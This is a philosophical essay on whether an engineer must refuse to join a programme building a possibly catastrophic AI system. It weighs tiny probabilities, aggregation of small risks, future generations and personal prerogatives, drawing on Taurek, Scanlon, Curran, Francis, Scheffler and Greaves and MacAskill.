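Barrington gives several examples in which the rule leads to strange results. Suppose a clinician ignores any risk below one in 500,000. She has a vaccine dose with a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient, and she mixes a chemical into another dose to see it turn pink, which raises its risk to one in a million. By her rule, it does not matter which dose she injects. Similarly, the chance of hitting someone on the drive to work is small enough to ignore. If hitting anyone would also set off the world's nuclear weapons, the driver should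 obviously stay at home, but the rule treats the two drives the same. The engineer's case is uncomfortably similar, because a refusal may also have only a small chance of affecting a catastrophe.

The rule's results also depend on how people describe the danger. Suppose a commander ignores probabilities below 0.3 per cent. He must not test a missile that has a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting an occupied building. But if the missile could hit either of two occupied buildings, but not both, with a 0.2 per cent chance for each, he can ignore both possibilities and fire. Similarly, an engineer could list a hundred ways for an AI system to go wrong and dismiss them one at a time.

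People wear seat belts to guard against very small risks, but as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues, this doesn't show that a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit justifies any sacrifice. Fastening a belt takes seconds, and over decades of journeys the risk it guards against adds up to one that is no longer tiny. The engineer would give up her career for a single small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

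The engineer's case is still much less extreme than the devil's. He can always offer a bigger prize to make up for worse odds, but she cannot save more than the 8 billion people alive. And although her chance of preventing the catastrophe is minute, the catastrophe is not improbable if Hubinger is roughly right. Within these limits, multiplying the odds by the lives at stake seems reasonable. A better reason for caution is that the judge could find hardly any evidence of whether her refusal removes a millionth of the danger or a hundred-millionth. A case for a duty is not very strong if it holds only under the larger guess.

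### Counting people who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. If the judge adds trillions of future people to the 8 billion alive today, even a tiny reduction in the risk from one refusal can seem decisive.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the probability-weighted total of all the value the future might contain may be undefined. This happens with some gambles because adding their possible gains and losses in a different order gives a different total. If the future is like this, expected value theory cannot rank any option above any other, so the engineer cannot use it to decide whether refusing is better than joining. Wilkinson thinks a stronger version of the theory can solve the problem. Someone who counts only people now alive avoids the problem.

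Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* raises a problem that is worst for people who think the danger is great. In its simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. That is only four centuries' worth if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The gain is f × v, whatever r is. When the risk is high, the cut prevents more, but the people it saves face the same high risk in the next century, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing a millionth of this century's risk is therefore worth a millionth of the value of one century, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent.

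Reducing the risk is worth much more if the danger soon passes. Suppose the 20 per cent risk per century lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they spend, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

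Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the danger to pass soon: humanity will grow wiser, richer societies will spend more on safety, and people will settle other planets. He finds none of them convincing. He sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, for example by giving control to one body that can manage every other risk. This is a significant gap when the danger comes from AI, because an AI system that did not kill everyone might change the risks in every later century.

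His argument does little to weaken the case for protecting people alive today, which he accepts may be enough to justify some efforts to prevent extinction. The engineer's 800 or 40 expected lives do not depend on counting future generations. The judge needs some reason to think that later centuries will be much safer than this one to raise those figures by counting the engineer's possible descendants and everyone else's.

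## Decide whether small chances for many people add up

The engineer's refusal saves 40 lives on average by giving everyone alive a slightly better chance of survival, about five in a billion each, while she is nearly certain to lose her career. If it is right to add those chances together, her ruined career is weighed against 40 deaths. Otherwise, perhaps no single person has enough at stake to outweigh her loss.

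### Adding claims and refusing to add them

Full aggregation is the view that benefits and harms to different people can always be added together. Consequentialists usually accept it, and on their view the engineer's refusal plainly does more good than harm. But full aggregation implies that enough headaches are worse than a death, so someone who could prevent only one or the other ought to prevent the headaches and let a person die. Many people find this very hard to accept.

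In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) rejected adding up people's losses altogether. He imagines having a small supply of a life-saving drug. One of six dying people needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an equal chance, even if it were fifty against one. His reason is that none of the five would lose more than his own life. Taurek would save five equally valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because he cares about objects for their value, but he cares about people's losses because of what those losses mean to them.

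Now suppose the drug belongs to David, the man who needs all of it. Taurek thinks David may keep it. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" None of the five could expect David to die for their sake alone, so Taurek concludes that the five together cannot expect it either. The engineer could say something similar to 8 billion people. None of them could reasonably ask her to give up her career to improve their own odds by five in a billion, and on Taurek's view the number of people asking makes no difference.

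Taurek also claims that if David may save himself, a bystander who owns the drug may save David. Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) illustrates this reasoning with a choice between saving one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. The second stranger may save his own arm, and Taurek assumes that what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do. Parfit asks whether his situation might differ from ours. People who believe in prerogatives can answer that it does, because the arm is his. They can let David keep his drug and still insist that a bystander should save the five. If they are right, the engineer may be permitted to protect her career, but the number of people on the other side still matters.

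### Jones and the football match

The best-known case against full aggregation comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and is quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a World Cup match with a large audience has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram, writing during a World Cup, doubted that most people would agree.

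Scanlon's verdict follows from his contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if other people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Each person may object only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football, and the viewers cannot combine their complaints into a stronger one.

Taurek would flip a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or two, but Scanlon would save the two. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay by the research group Rethink Priorities on choosing between charities, describes his argument. If you flipped a coin, the second person in the pair could complain that you were treating the choice as one against one, as if he were not there. The essay extends this reasoning to lesser harms. If you must choose between saving one person from death and saving others from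 paralysis, each extra person facing paralysis seems to call for some response, until eventually you ought to save the larger group.

Limited aggregation is a position between Taurek's and full aggregation. Frances Kamm defends a version of it, and Voorhoeve (2014) gave it a precise form in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. You then add up the claims that count, giving more weight to stronger ones, and satisfy the side with the larger total. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

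Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which harms count against a death by asking what a person could permissibly put ahead of a stranger's life. You may save yourself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger from dying, so paraplegia counts, but you may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches do not. Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people in which 64 per cent gave this pair of answers about paraplegia and headaches, and only about 5 per cent thought that enough headaches could outweigh a death. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence about the wider public.

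Death is a far greater harm than losing a career. If the engineer's refusal were certain to save 40 people, all 40 claims would count under limited aggregation, and together they would easily outweigh hers. The difficulty arises only because her refusal gives each person just a tiny chance of being saved.

### What Jones shows about great stakes

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses Jones to argue against one way of avoiding this difficulty, the claim that when enough is at stake, one ought simply to do whatever is best. This claim is an early form of the stakes-sensitivity principle. If watching the match is good for each viewer, and if enough small goods can exceed any large one, then with a big enough audience, leaving Jones in pain is the better outcome by as wide a margin as you like. Yet it still seems that we ought to save him. Mogensen adds that his argument needs only the weaker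 judgement that we may save him.

Someone could reply that saving Jones is the better outcome however large the audience. Mogensen argues against this in small steps. Sparing a much larger group pain that is only slightly less intense would surely be better than freeing Jones. Sparing an even larger group something slightly milder would be better still, and so on, until we reach an enormous group who would be annoyed at missing part of a match. If each step is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from step to step, then sparing that enormous group the annoyance is better than saving Jones.

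The obvious worry is that the same chain might prove that we ought to leave Jones where he is, since at each step it seems we ought to help the larger group. Mogensen answers that "ought to do A rather than B" does not carry over in this way. He borrows an example about a runaway train:

- You ought to divert the train so that it kills one woman, rather than let it kill five people.
- You ought to let it kill the five, rather than push the woman into its path, which would stop it but leave her with a life barely worth living.

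If these judgements formed a chain, you ought to divert the train and kill her rather than push her. But pushing her is better for her, since she survives, and worse for nobody. So it is false that you ought to kill her instead, even though both earlier judgements seem right. Judgements about what to do depend partly on how each option treats people, which changes with the alternative, but judgements about which outcome is better do not seem to.

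This defeats the claim that great stakes always settle what one ought to do, but a defender could still claim that they do when the harms are serious. Mogensen himself doubts that the Jones case shows much about catastrophe. He thinks nobody should take seriously a view on which we ought to save one identified patient rather than vaccinate a whole population even when the vaccine would save billions of lives. The engineer can appeal to Jones only if a five-in-a-billion chance of survival is as trivial as watching fifteen minutes of football.

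### Measuring each person's chance

Whether they are that trivial depends on how we measure a claim when the outcome is uncertain. On the ex ante view, we measure it by the person's chances before the outcome is known. Emma Curran applies this view to an AI catastrophe in *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025). A philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk. It would save 50 lives on average, five times as many as the treatment, but it would improve each citizen's chance of survival by only five in ten million.

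Curran argues that such small chances should not count against near-certain death. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road where visibility is poor. He must cross to help, despite a very small risk that a car will kill him. Under Voorhoeve's test, a claim is too weak to count against the child's if Harry may not give it priority. The citizens' claims also rest on small chances, so they count no more than headaches do.

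The chances in the engineer's case are a hundred times smaller still. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) gives a figure of about one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. The engineer's refusal would protect each person from a risk one-twentieth as large, and it would be strange for someone to ask her to give up her career for that. Losing a career is a smaller harm than dying, but it is still vastly worse than bearing a risk of this size.

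The usual reason for measuring claims this way is that life is full of small risks. Suppose we could vaccinate 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, with a vaccine that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each child. About 100 would die. If each of those deaths counts as a certainty, it outweighs any single child's illness, so a theory that forbids adding would forbid the vaccine. But if the disease is bad enough, vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand, so on the ex ante measure nobody has a complaint. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues more generally that principles which really do avoid adding would "rule out all action" if applied to ordinary conduct that puts others at some risk.

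The ex ante measure also has trouble when many people each face a small risk. In one of Francis's cases, a lottery will pick 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die, and you can save either all 800 or Ted, a Californian. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being picked, while Ted is certain to die without help. Measured ex ante, each New Yorker's claim looks too weak to count, which implies that you should save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis thinks this is plainly wrong.

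### Counting whoever would die

Those who agree with Francis about Ted may prefer ex post claims, which belong to whoever turns out to suffer the harm. In the New York lottery, 800 people will certainly die, and we can give their deaths full weight even though we don't yet know who they are. Rüger thinks contractualists should use an amended version of this approach instead of measuring claims ex ante.

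This seems to help the case for refusal, but Curran argues that it does not help with catastrophes. If each person's risk were independent of everyone else's, as with a rare illness, removing a risk of five in a billion from 8 billion people would almost certainly save somebody, and probably about 40 people. The engineer could then justify her ruined career by pointing to the people she expected to save. But because extinction either happens or does not, her refusal has one chance in 200 million of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Each of the 8 billion people has a claim against death, but that claim has only one part in 200 million of its full strength because her refusal is so unlikely to matter.

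The same reasoning would rule out some policies that nearly everyone supports. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in the city below. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the money could instead save Donald, a patient in another city who is otherwise sure to die. The project saves 5,000 lives on average, so a government that treated Donald instead would seem to be making a terrible mistake. Curran replies that we should judge whole programmes of disaster prevention, which we do expect to save people over many years and many volcanoes.

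That reply doesn't fit human extinction, which can happen only once, though a group of engineers might still appeal to something like it. If closing the programme would cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points, the closure would give everyone alive a one-in-fifty chance of being saved, and a claim that strong surely weighs against the loss of a career. But each person has that claim against all the people who could close the programme together. One engineer who refuses alone gives each person five chances in a billion, and it is not obvious that she can take credit for more.

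### Why tiny chances might still count

Francis accepts limited aggregation and argues that small risks of death always count against certain death. He starts from the New York lottery, where the 8 million claims must count if we are to save the 800. He argues that whether one person's claim counts cannot depend on what happens to everyone else, because that would abandon the idea of looking at people one at a time. So each New Yorker's claim must still count if the risks are tied together, so that there is a one in ten thousand chance that all 8 million die and otherwise nobody does. He concludes that we should remove that risk, which saves 800 lives on average, rather than save 100 Texans who are certain to die.

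Curran objects to a related proposal, which is to decide which claims count before discounting them for probability. She gives the case of a new flight path over a remote island. The route would save a great many travellers time but impose a tiny risk on the island's only inhabitant, who might be killed by a falling plane. If his claim counted as a claim against death, the travellers' convenience would not count at all, and it would always be wrong to impose a small risk of death for the sake of a lesser benefit.

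Francis avoids this result by separating two effects of a claim's strength. A small risk of death is strong enough to count when others face certain death, but too weak to stop smaller claims from being counted against it. So the islander's claim goes into the sum at its small expected value, and so do the travellers' claims. In the engineer's case, everyone's claim counts because everyone might die, and each claim weighs as much as five billionths of a death, so together they weigh as much as 40 deaths.

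Suppose someone will pick a Californian at random and kill them unless you let a very large number of Texans suffer migraines. Each Californian faces only a tiny risk, so on Francis's view enough migraines can outweigh the death. The philosopher Joe Horton thinks any theory with this implication has failed, since limited aggregation was supposed to put deaths ahead of trivial harms. Francis replies that we already accept such trade-offs. He estimates very roughly that air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year, and few people think we must stop making them. It would be much harder to carry on if the factories were sure to kill several people whose names we knew.

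Francis's position seems the safest of these for judging a catastrophe, because the others struggle to explain why a government should bother with the volcano. Curran recognizes this difficulty and suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently protect one person from a crowd with trivial complaints and also let us guard against unlikely disasters. Accepting Francis's position doesn't establish that the engineer must refuse. The 40 deaths give her a reason to refuse, but she may still be permitted, as David was, to put her own loss first.

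The choice of measure also affects the duty not to endanger others. If the engineer joins, her work adds about 800 expected deaths, or a one-in-ten-million risk for each person. On the ex ante measure, nobody has a much stronger complaint against her than they would about a single car trip, so she might conclude that she wrongs no one. If small risks add up, her work is 800 times as serious as exposing one person to certain death. Anyone who adds up the 8 billion small chances in favour of refusing should also add up the small risks she imposes by joining.

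### People who would never exist

The figure of 40 lives leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Curran cites a conservative estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. If we add them up in the same way, one chance in 200 million of preventing extinction is worth about 500,000 future lives, and the original 40 barely change the total.

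But it is unclear who would have these claims. Rethink Priorities points out that any particular possible person will almost certainly never exist, whatever we do, so their ex ante claim is close to nothing. And if humanity dies out, nobody has missed out on a life. Curran sets these doubts aside and treats future people as if they had the same kind of claims as people alive now. Even so, each claim is extremely weak if our efforts can change that person's prospects only by a tiny amount. Anyone who rejects adding small chances will therefore think it makes no difference if there are trillions of such people.

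People who do add up small chances also face the non-identity problem. Many choices affect who is born as well as how well people live, and a person who owes her existence to a choice can hardly complain that it left her worse off. Mogensen gives the example of Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be sighted. Assuming that blindness makes a life go less well, most people think she ought to wait. But if she doesn't, her child is no worse off, because that child could not have been born sighted.

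Mogensen argues that waiting would be better but may not be required. Hiroko would be permitted to have a blind child if her only alternative were no child, and to have no child if her only alternative were a sighted one. He thinks anyone who says she must choose the sighted child over the blind one needs to explain why. He does not treat this as a proof, because being permitted to choose A over B and B over C does not always mean being permitted to choose A over C. You may break a lunch date to attempt a dangerous rescue, and you may play video games rather than attempt the rescue, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games.

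The lunch date also shows that a reason can justify an act without being able to require it. The chance to save a life at great risk justifies breaking the promise, but does not oblige you to go. Mogensen suggests that the value of creating happy lives may work the same way. On this view, the generations who might follow us could justify the engineer in breaking a promise to her employer, but could not make it her duty to refuse, however many of them there are. Mogensen argues that if Hiroko may conceive now once, she may do so any number of times in similar circumstances, so the total good she passes up could grow without limit even though no single choice is wrong.

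He allows that lives full of suffering may be different, since many people think a couple have a duty not to conceive a child who would only suffer. If the engineer feared that the system would cause a long and miserable future rather than extinction, the people who would live in it might well add to her duty. When the danger is extinction, her duty has to be based mainly on the interests of people already alive, unless there is some obligation to bring happy people into existence. Most of us do not think that a couple who could have a happy child owe it to that child to conceive, and anyone who agrees has a good reason to leave the engineer's figure at 40.

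## Weigh the refuser's loss against what is at stake

Many people who would let Taurek's David keep the drug that could save five others might hesitate if it could save five thousand. Likewise, if the engineer's refusal counts as saving 40 lives, whether she must refuse depends on how much more weight she may give her own loss than a stranger's equal loss.

Call that extra weight the multiplier, M, so that someone with an M of 10 may count her own loss ten times over. This gives a simple rule for the duty to help:

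refusal is required when expected lives saved > M × the refuser's loss, counted in lives

The rule is easiest to apply to someone who would die for refusing. Suppose another engineer works under a regime that executes people who refuse, and her refusal would also save 40 expected lives. Her loss is one life. If M is 10, she must refuse, because 40 is more than 10. If M is 100, she may take the job, and refusing would be heroic. The break-even value of M is 40.

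The first engineer would lose her career, not her life, so the judge has to value the career as a fraction of a life. A rough method is to ask what risk of death she would accept to keep it. If the highest risk she would accept is one in ten, the career is worth a tenth of a life to her. With an M of 10, she must then refuse if refusing saves more than one expected life, and with an M of 100, if it saves more than ten. Refusing saves 40, so she must refuse in both cases, and she may join only if M is 400 or more. Since she has some reason to overstate her loss, the judge might ask what risk most people would accept to keep a career like hers, which is probably well below one in ten.

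These conclusions depend heavily on the estimate that one refusal saves 40 expected lives. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands, Hurka contrasts an M of 2, which leaves morality very demanding, with an M of 100, which makes it much less demanding. Those values differ by a factor of 50, but the estimate of how much danger one refusal removes could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. If the true figure is 0.04 expected lives, the first engineer is permitted to join even with an M of 2.

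### What the multiplier compares

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, states this kind of prerogative more carefully. He compares how much worse the outcome would be if you put yourself first with how much you would sacrifice if you didn't. Your own death also makes the outcome worse, so dying to save 40 people improves it by only 39 lives. Strictly, then, if M is 10, the condemned engineer must refuse once she would save more than 11 people, though the difference hardly matters at these numbers.

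More importantly, Scheffler's test compares what you do with every better option, not only the best one. Suppose the condemned engineer could ask to work on finding faults in the system. This would save 10 expected lives, and she would lose a promotion worth a hundredth of a life to her. If M is 100, she does not have to refuse, because the 40 expected lives that refusing would save are fewer than 100. But she may not accept the job as offered, because 10 is more than 100 × 0.01. So showing that she need not refuse is not enough to justify what she did instead.

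Some losses may not deserve extra weight. Scheffler doubts that morality has to make room for a mercenary's love of violence or the career of a sadist who tortures political prisoners. The engineer's ambitions are nothing like theirs, but if she would miss the thrill of building this particular system, it would be odd to count that thrill ten times over against the people the system endangers. Her salary, her home and her family's security have a much better claim to extra weight.

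Scheffler also suggests that people who make a promise or voluntarily take on a special responsibility ordinarily lose the right to put their own interests ahead of those of the people they are bound to. Unlike the weather forecaster, a safety inspector may have undertaken to protect the public, in which case her M may be close to 1 when the public is in danger.

Refusing also protects the engineer herself, but this barely reduces her loss. It raises her chance of survival by only five in a billion, which is worth half a millionth of a life even with an M of 100.

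### A permission with its own weight

If M measures the strength of a reason to protect yourself, then a strong enough reason ought to make self-protection the right thing to do. With an M of 100, the condemned engineer's reason to stay alive would outweigh her reason to save 40 people, so refusing would be a mistake. That is the wrong result, because a prerogative is meant to permit her not to refuse without condemning her if she does.

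Hurka describes two attempts to avoid it. Parfit held that the two kinds of reason can be compared only roughly, so in a range of cases neither outweighs the other and people may act on either. But it would be surprising if our freedom to make sacrifices or not depended on this kind of vagueness. Douglas Portmore separates what is morally permitted from what is rational. He accepts that giving up your life to save two other people is irrational, though morally permitted, which is hard to say about Urmson's soldier.

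Hurka and Esther Shubert, Daniel Muñoz and Theron Pummer prefer to say that a permission competes with the duty to help, and that permissions have weights just as duties do. A weighty permission can defeat a duty to help, so the condemned engineer may take the job if her permission is weighty enough. But a permission never counts against doing what it lets you avoid, so she may also refuse. This does not change the break-even point. On this view people may also be permitted to count their own good for somewhat less than other people's, which fits the common belief that it is not wrong to give up a larger benefit so that someone else can have a smaller one.

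In *What We Owe to Ourselves*, Muñoz (2019) explains where such a permission might come from. You have a spare kidney, and a stranger needs it more than you do. Nobody else may take it, because it is yours. Muñoz thinks you have the same right against yourself, so you can answer a demand for the kidney by pointing out that it is yours. You can waive the right just by choosing to donate, so it never makes donating wrong. He thinks the usual appeal to self-interest cannot explain this, because if your own interests have extra weight for you, it is unclear what is so good about sacrificing them.

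If Muñoz is right, the judge should ask what belongs to the refuser as well as how much she would lose. The condemned engineer's life is clearly hers, but the other engineer has no such claim to her security clearance, since a government can withdraw it without violating anyone's rights. Her claim to keep her career may therefore be weaker than its value to her suggests. She still has a right to choose her work. Seana Shiffrin and Pummer have argued that people may choose the main course of their own lives even when a different career would help others a little more at no greater cost to themselves. This is a good reason not to insist that everyone take the most useful job available, but the argument concerns small differences in benefit, and 40 lives is a large one.

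### A weight that rises with the loss

A constant M gives strange results when losses are small. If M is 100, someone with forty years left to live may let a stranger drown to avoid losing a hundredth of that time, about five months. Lowering M to 10 raises the figure to four years, which is more plausible, but it also requires her to give up her own life to save eleven strangers, which many people think is too much to ask. Hurka reports the worry, which he credits to Helen Frowe among others, that no single weight will give believable answers in every case.

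Frances Kamm, Tim Mulgan and Pummer can answer much of this worry, because they let the weight on a person's own loss rise with its size, perhaps from 5 for a headache to 30 for a life. People may then keep their own lives rather than save quite a large number of others, but may not let someone drown to keep a few months of life.

On such a scale the condemned engineer's M might be 30. Her refusal saves 40 expected lives, so she must refuse. If her replacement does 97 per cent of the work instead of 95, refusing saves only 24 and she may accept the job. The weight for a lost career would presumably lie between 5 and 30. Even at 30, a career worth a tenth of a life cannot outweigh more than three expected lives, so the first engineer must still refuse. Letting the weight rise therefore helps the person who faces execution much more than the person who faces unemployment.

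### An M of 50 million

The M needed to decline grows in proportion to the number of people the judge counts. *What does the future ask of us?* (Mogensen, 2019) gives an extreme example, using an estimate from Nick Bostrom. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with at least a billion people alive at any time, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives on average. If you could make that cut only by dying, a prerogative would let you refuse only if it allowed you to value your own life at more than 100 million times a stranger's.

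The condemned engineer's refusal cuts the risk by half as much, one in 200 million, so her break-even point is 50 million.

| People counted | Expected lives saved | Smallest M that lets her join if refusing means death | Smallest M if refusing costs a tenth of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion alive today | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| The same, but refusing removes a tenth as much risk | 4 | 4 | 40 |
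| 100 trillion future people | 500,000 | 500,000 | 5 million |
| 10¹⁶ future people | 50 million | 50 million | 500 million |

Even 10¹⁶ is a fairly conservative figure. Larger estimates assume that people settle other star systems and that minds run on computers. Mogensen reports that if we give these estimates a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion lives. With stakes that large, it is no longer useful to discuss what M should be.

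Mogensen's calculation assumes that the value of an outcome is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so an extra happy life always adds value. Someone who thinks we don't owe it to possible people to create them can use only the first two rows of the table. If possible people count in full, the prerogative offers very little protection unless some argument supports an M in the millions.

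The usual arguments for prerogatives don't justify an M that large. Scheffler argues that each of us sees the world from a personal point of view, caring about our own projects out of all proportion to their importance to the world, and that morality should reflect this. That is a good argument for an M above 1. But how much I care about my own projects has nothing to do with how many people might live over the next billion years, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the right M were large enough to offset their interests. Scheffler himself wants a prerogative that does not let people pursue their projects whatever the consequences.

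The argument that our bodies and time are our own supports a wide margin, but owning something does not usually entitle us to withhold it in every emergency. Firefighters may knock down a house to stop a city from burning, though the house belongs to its owner. Muñoz, who also starts from what is ours, says that we may use our bodies and belongings as we like "within reasonable limits". Kamm and Seth Lazar have argued that always having to do what is best would make us mere means to the general good. But the people who would die are not mere means either, and with an M of 50 million the condemned engineer could let nearly 50 million of them die to save herself.

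A constant M of that size would also have absurd results in ordinary life. For someone with forty years to live, a fifty-millionth of that is about 25 seconds, so she would be allowed to let a child drown rather than lose half a minute of her life. A rising weight avoids this, but it would have to climb from 5 for a headache to 50 million for a life, and none of its defenders has suggested anything like that. Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's later paper on the subject calls such a weighting very hard to justify if future people are much like us apart from their cultures and technology.

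### A ceiling on what anyone must bear

Some people will object that the arithmetic is wrong because it implies that a person can be required to bear any loss if enough is at stake. Scheffler asks in a note whether there is a maximum loss that can be required, and leaves the question open. If there is, M has no upper limit once the loss reaches that size, though the ordinary rule still applies to smaller losses.

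A ceiling is somewhat plausible. Urmson asked whether anyone could decently tell the soldier in his example that he ought to have thrown himself on the grenade. Telling someone that she ought to have let a regime torture her to death is even harder to imagine, and it is not obvious that mentioning that more lives were at stake would make this easier. The ceiling also seems less arbitrary if a person's body is not available for others to use, since that would explain why death by torture, and not bankruptcy, is the standard candidate for a loss above it.

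Defenders still have to say where the ceiling is. If it lies at twenty years in prison, saving enough lives could oblige someone to serve twenty years less a day, but no number of lives could oblige her to serve the extra day. Lazar (2019), in *Accommodating Options*, makes a similar complaint about satisficing theories, which require people only to bring about a good enough outcome. He doesn't object to thresholds as such, but thinks a theory that uses one should offer some way to work out where it falls. He also thinks people may give their own interests considerable priority, but not infinite priority. A ceiling allows them to give infinite priority to avoiding any loss above it.

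Risk causes a worse problem. A person who leaves a secret weapons programme has some tiny chance of being caught and tortured to death. If no good can ever outweigh that loss, it is hard to see how any good could outweigh even a small chance of it, since a millionth of an unlimited weight is still unlimited. She would then never have to refuse, and nobody would ever have to cross a road to help a child, because there is always some chance that it will end horribly.

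To avoid this, the ceiling must apply only when the chance of the terrible loss is high enough, say 10 per cent. But then twelve people could each have a duty to run a 9 per cent risk of being tortured to death, although we should expect one of them to die that way. The group would have to accept a loss that morality could not demand of any one member. Perhaps that is acceptable, because no member has to run a risk above 10 per cent, but the ceiling is no longer the simple idea that morality can never demand some sacrifices.

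The ceiling also matters less as the refusal becomes more likely to work. If refusing were certain to prevent extinction, the condemned engineer would die either way, and refusing would change only how and when. The ceiling protects her most when she has one chance in 200 million of saving everyone, but many people will already think that she need not refuse in that case.

A judge can reasonably hold that duty never requires a person to accept near-certain death by torture, or perhaps a few things almost as bad, while admitting that exactly where this limit falls is a matter of judgement. The limit would not excuse the engineer who would lose her career. People lose careers to illness and redundancy every day, and few people would think that such a loss could excuse someone from saving a city.

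### The stakes-sensitivity principle

The judge may hope to reach a verdict without settling on any M. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. They rely on the stakes-sensitivity principle to get from what would be best to what people ought to do. Under this principle, one ought to choose a near-best option when very much is at stake, no serious constraint stands in the way, and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor.

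Greaves and MacAskill present this as a very moderate claim. They allow that some acts, such as saving your own child, may be permitted whatever the stakes, and that others, such as torture, may always be forbidden. They also point out that few people accept Kant's view that you may not lie even to save a friend's life. Anyone who thinks the friend's life justifies the lie already believes great stakes can override some moral considerations.

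The principle does not by itself make heroic refusal a duty, because heroic refusal by definition involves serious sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill mainly have in mind individual decisions about where to donate and which career to choose. They accept that these may involve sacrifices, but not the kind that anyone has a near-absolute permission to avoid. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, suggests that the principle might apply only to how people divide their charitable giving and other altruistic efforts. It could certainly apply to a programmer with three other job offers who would lose only a slightly higher salary by turning the government down. If her refusal would achieve a great deal, she ought to refuse, but doing so would not be heroic.

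A cost is "comparatively" minor if it is minor by the standards of what people can normally refuse to give up. If the comparison were with 50 million lives, the principle would cover the engineer again, because a career would be minor. But so would one person's death, and no prerogative could survive great stakes, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say that some may. Mogensen found a similar problem in an earlier version of the principle. If the stakes count as high only when they make prerogatives insignificant, the principle cannot be false, but it does not tell us whether any particular prerogative is insignificant. The judge still needs something like M to decide that.

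Greaves and MacAskill go further in one remark. They think it quite plausible that in wartime people lose their ordinary permission to consume luxuries, live with their families and even avoid significant risks to their lives. Elsewhere they mention a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War as a possible example of someone who has a duty to act even though he would only very slightly improve any other person's chances. His situation is much closer to the engineer's than a charitable donor's is.

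But he would also be doing his share alongside millions of others, many of them running the same risks. If nobody else in Britain had been willing to fight, few people would say that he had a duty to meet the invasion alone. His case therefore supports a duty to join a large refusal better than a duty to refuse alone. The engineer's government could also use the example against her, by arguing that the country faces an emergency and that she has no right to stay out of the programme.

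### Whether the duty to help is limited from the start

So far we have treated the duty to help as a duty to do as much good as possible, limited by a prerogative. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects this view and, with it, the stakes-sensitivity principle. She argues that deontologists can see the duty to help as limited by its nature, without a prerogative. On her view, we have to help others often enough, but we have latitude in how we do it, and we need not choose what would be best for them even when we would lose little by doing so.

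On Unruh's view the judge does not need to find an M of 50 million, because there was never a demand of that size to resist. A forecaster who has spent years volunteering at a hospice may already have fulfilled his duty to help, whatever his resignation might achieve.

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends the stakes-sensitivity principle, replies with an example of a rescue that requires no sacrifice. Someone is drowning, and your finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. It would hardly be decent to lift your finger without pressing the button and explain that you support music instead. Chappell then adds a second button, which supports the arts, and supposes that you can use only one of them. Even if you could choose the arts over one stranger's life, as some people may think, choosing them would clearly be indecent if the lifesaving button would prevent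 a genocide. So even if people have some latitude about whom to help, that latitude shrinks as the stakes rise.

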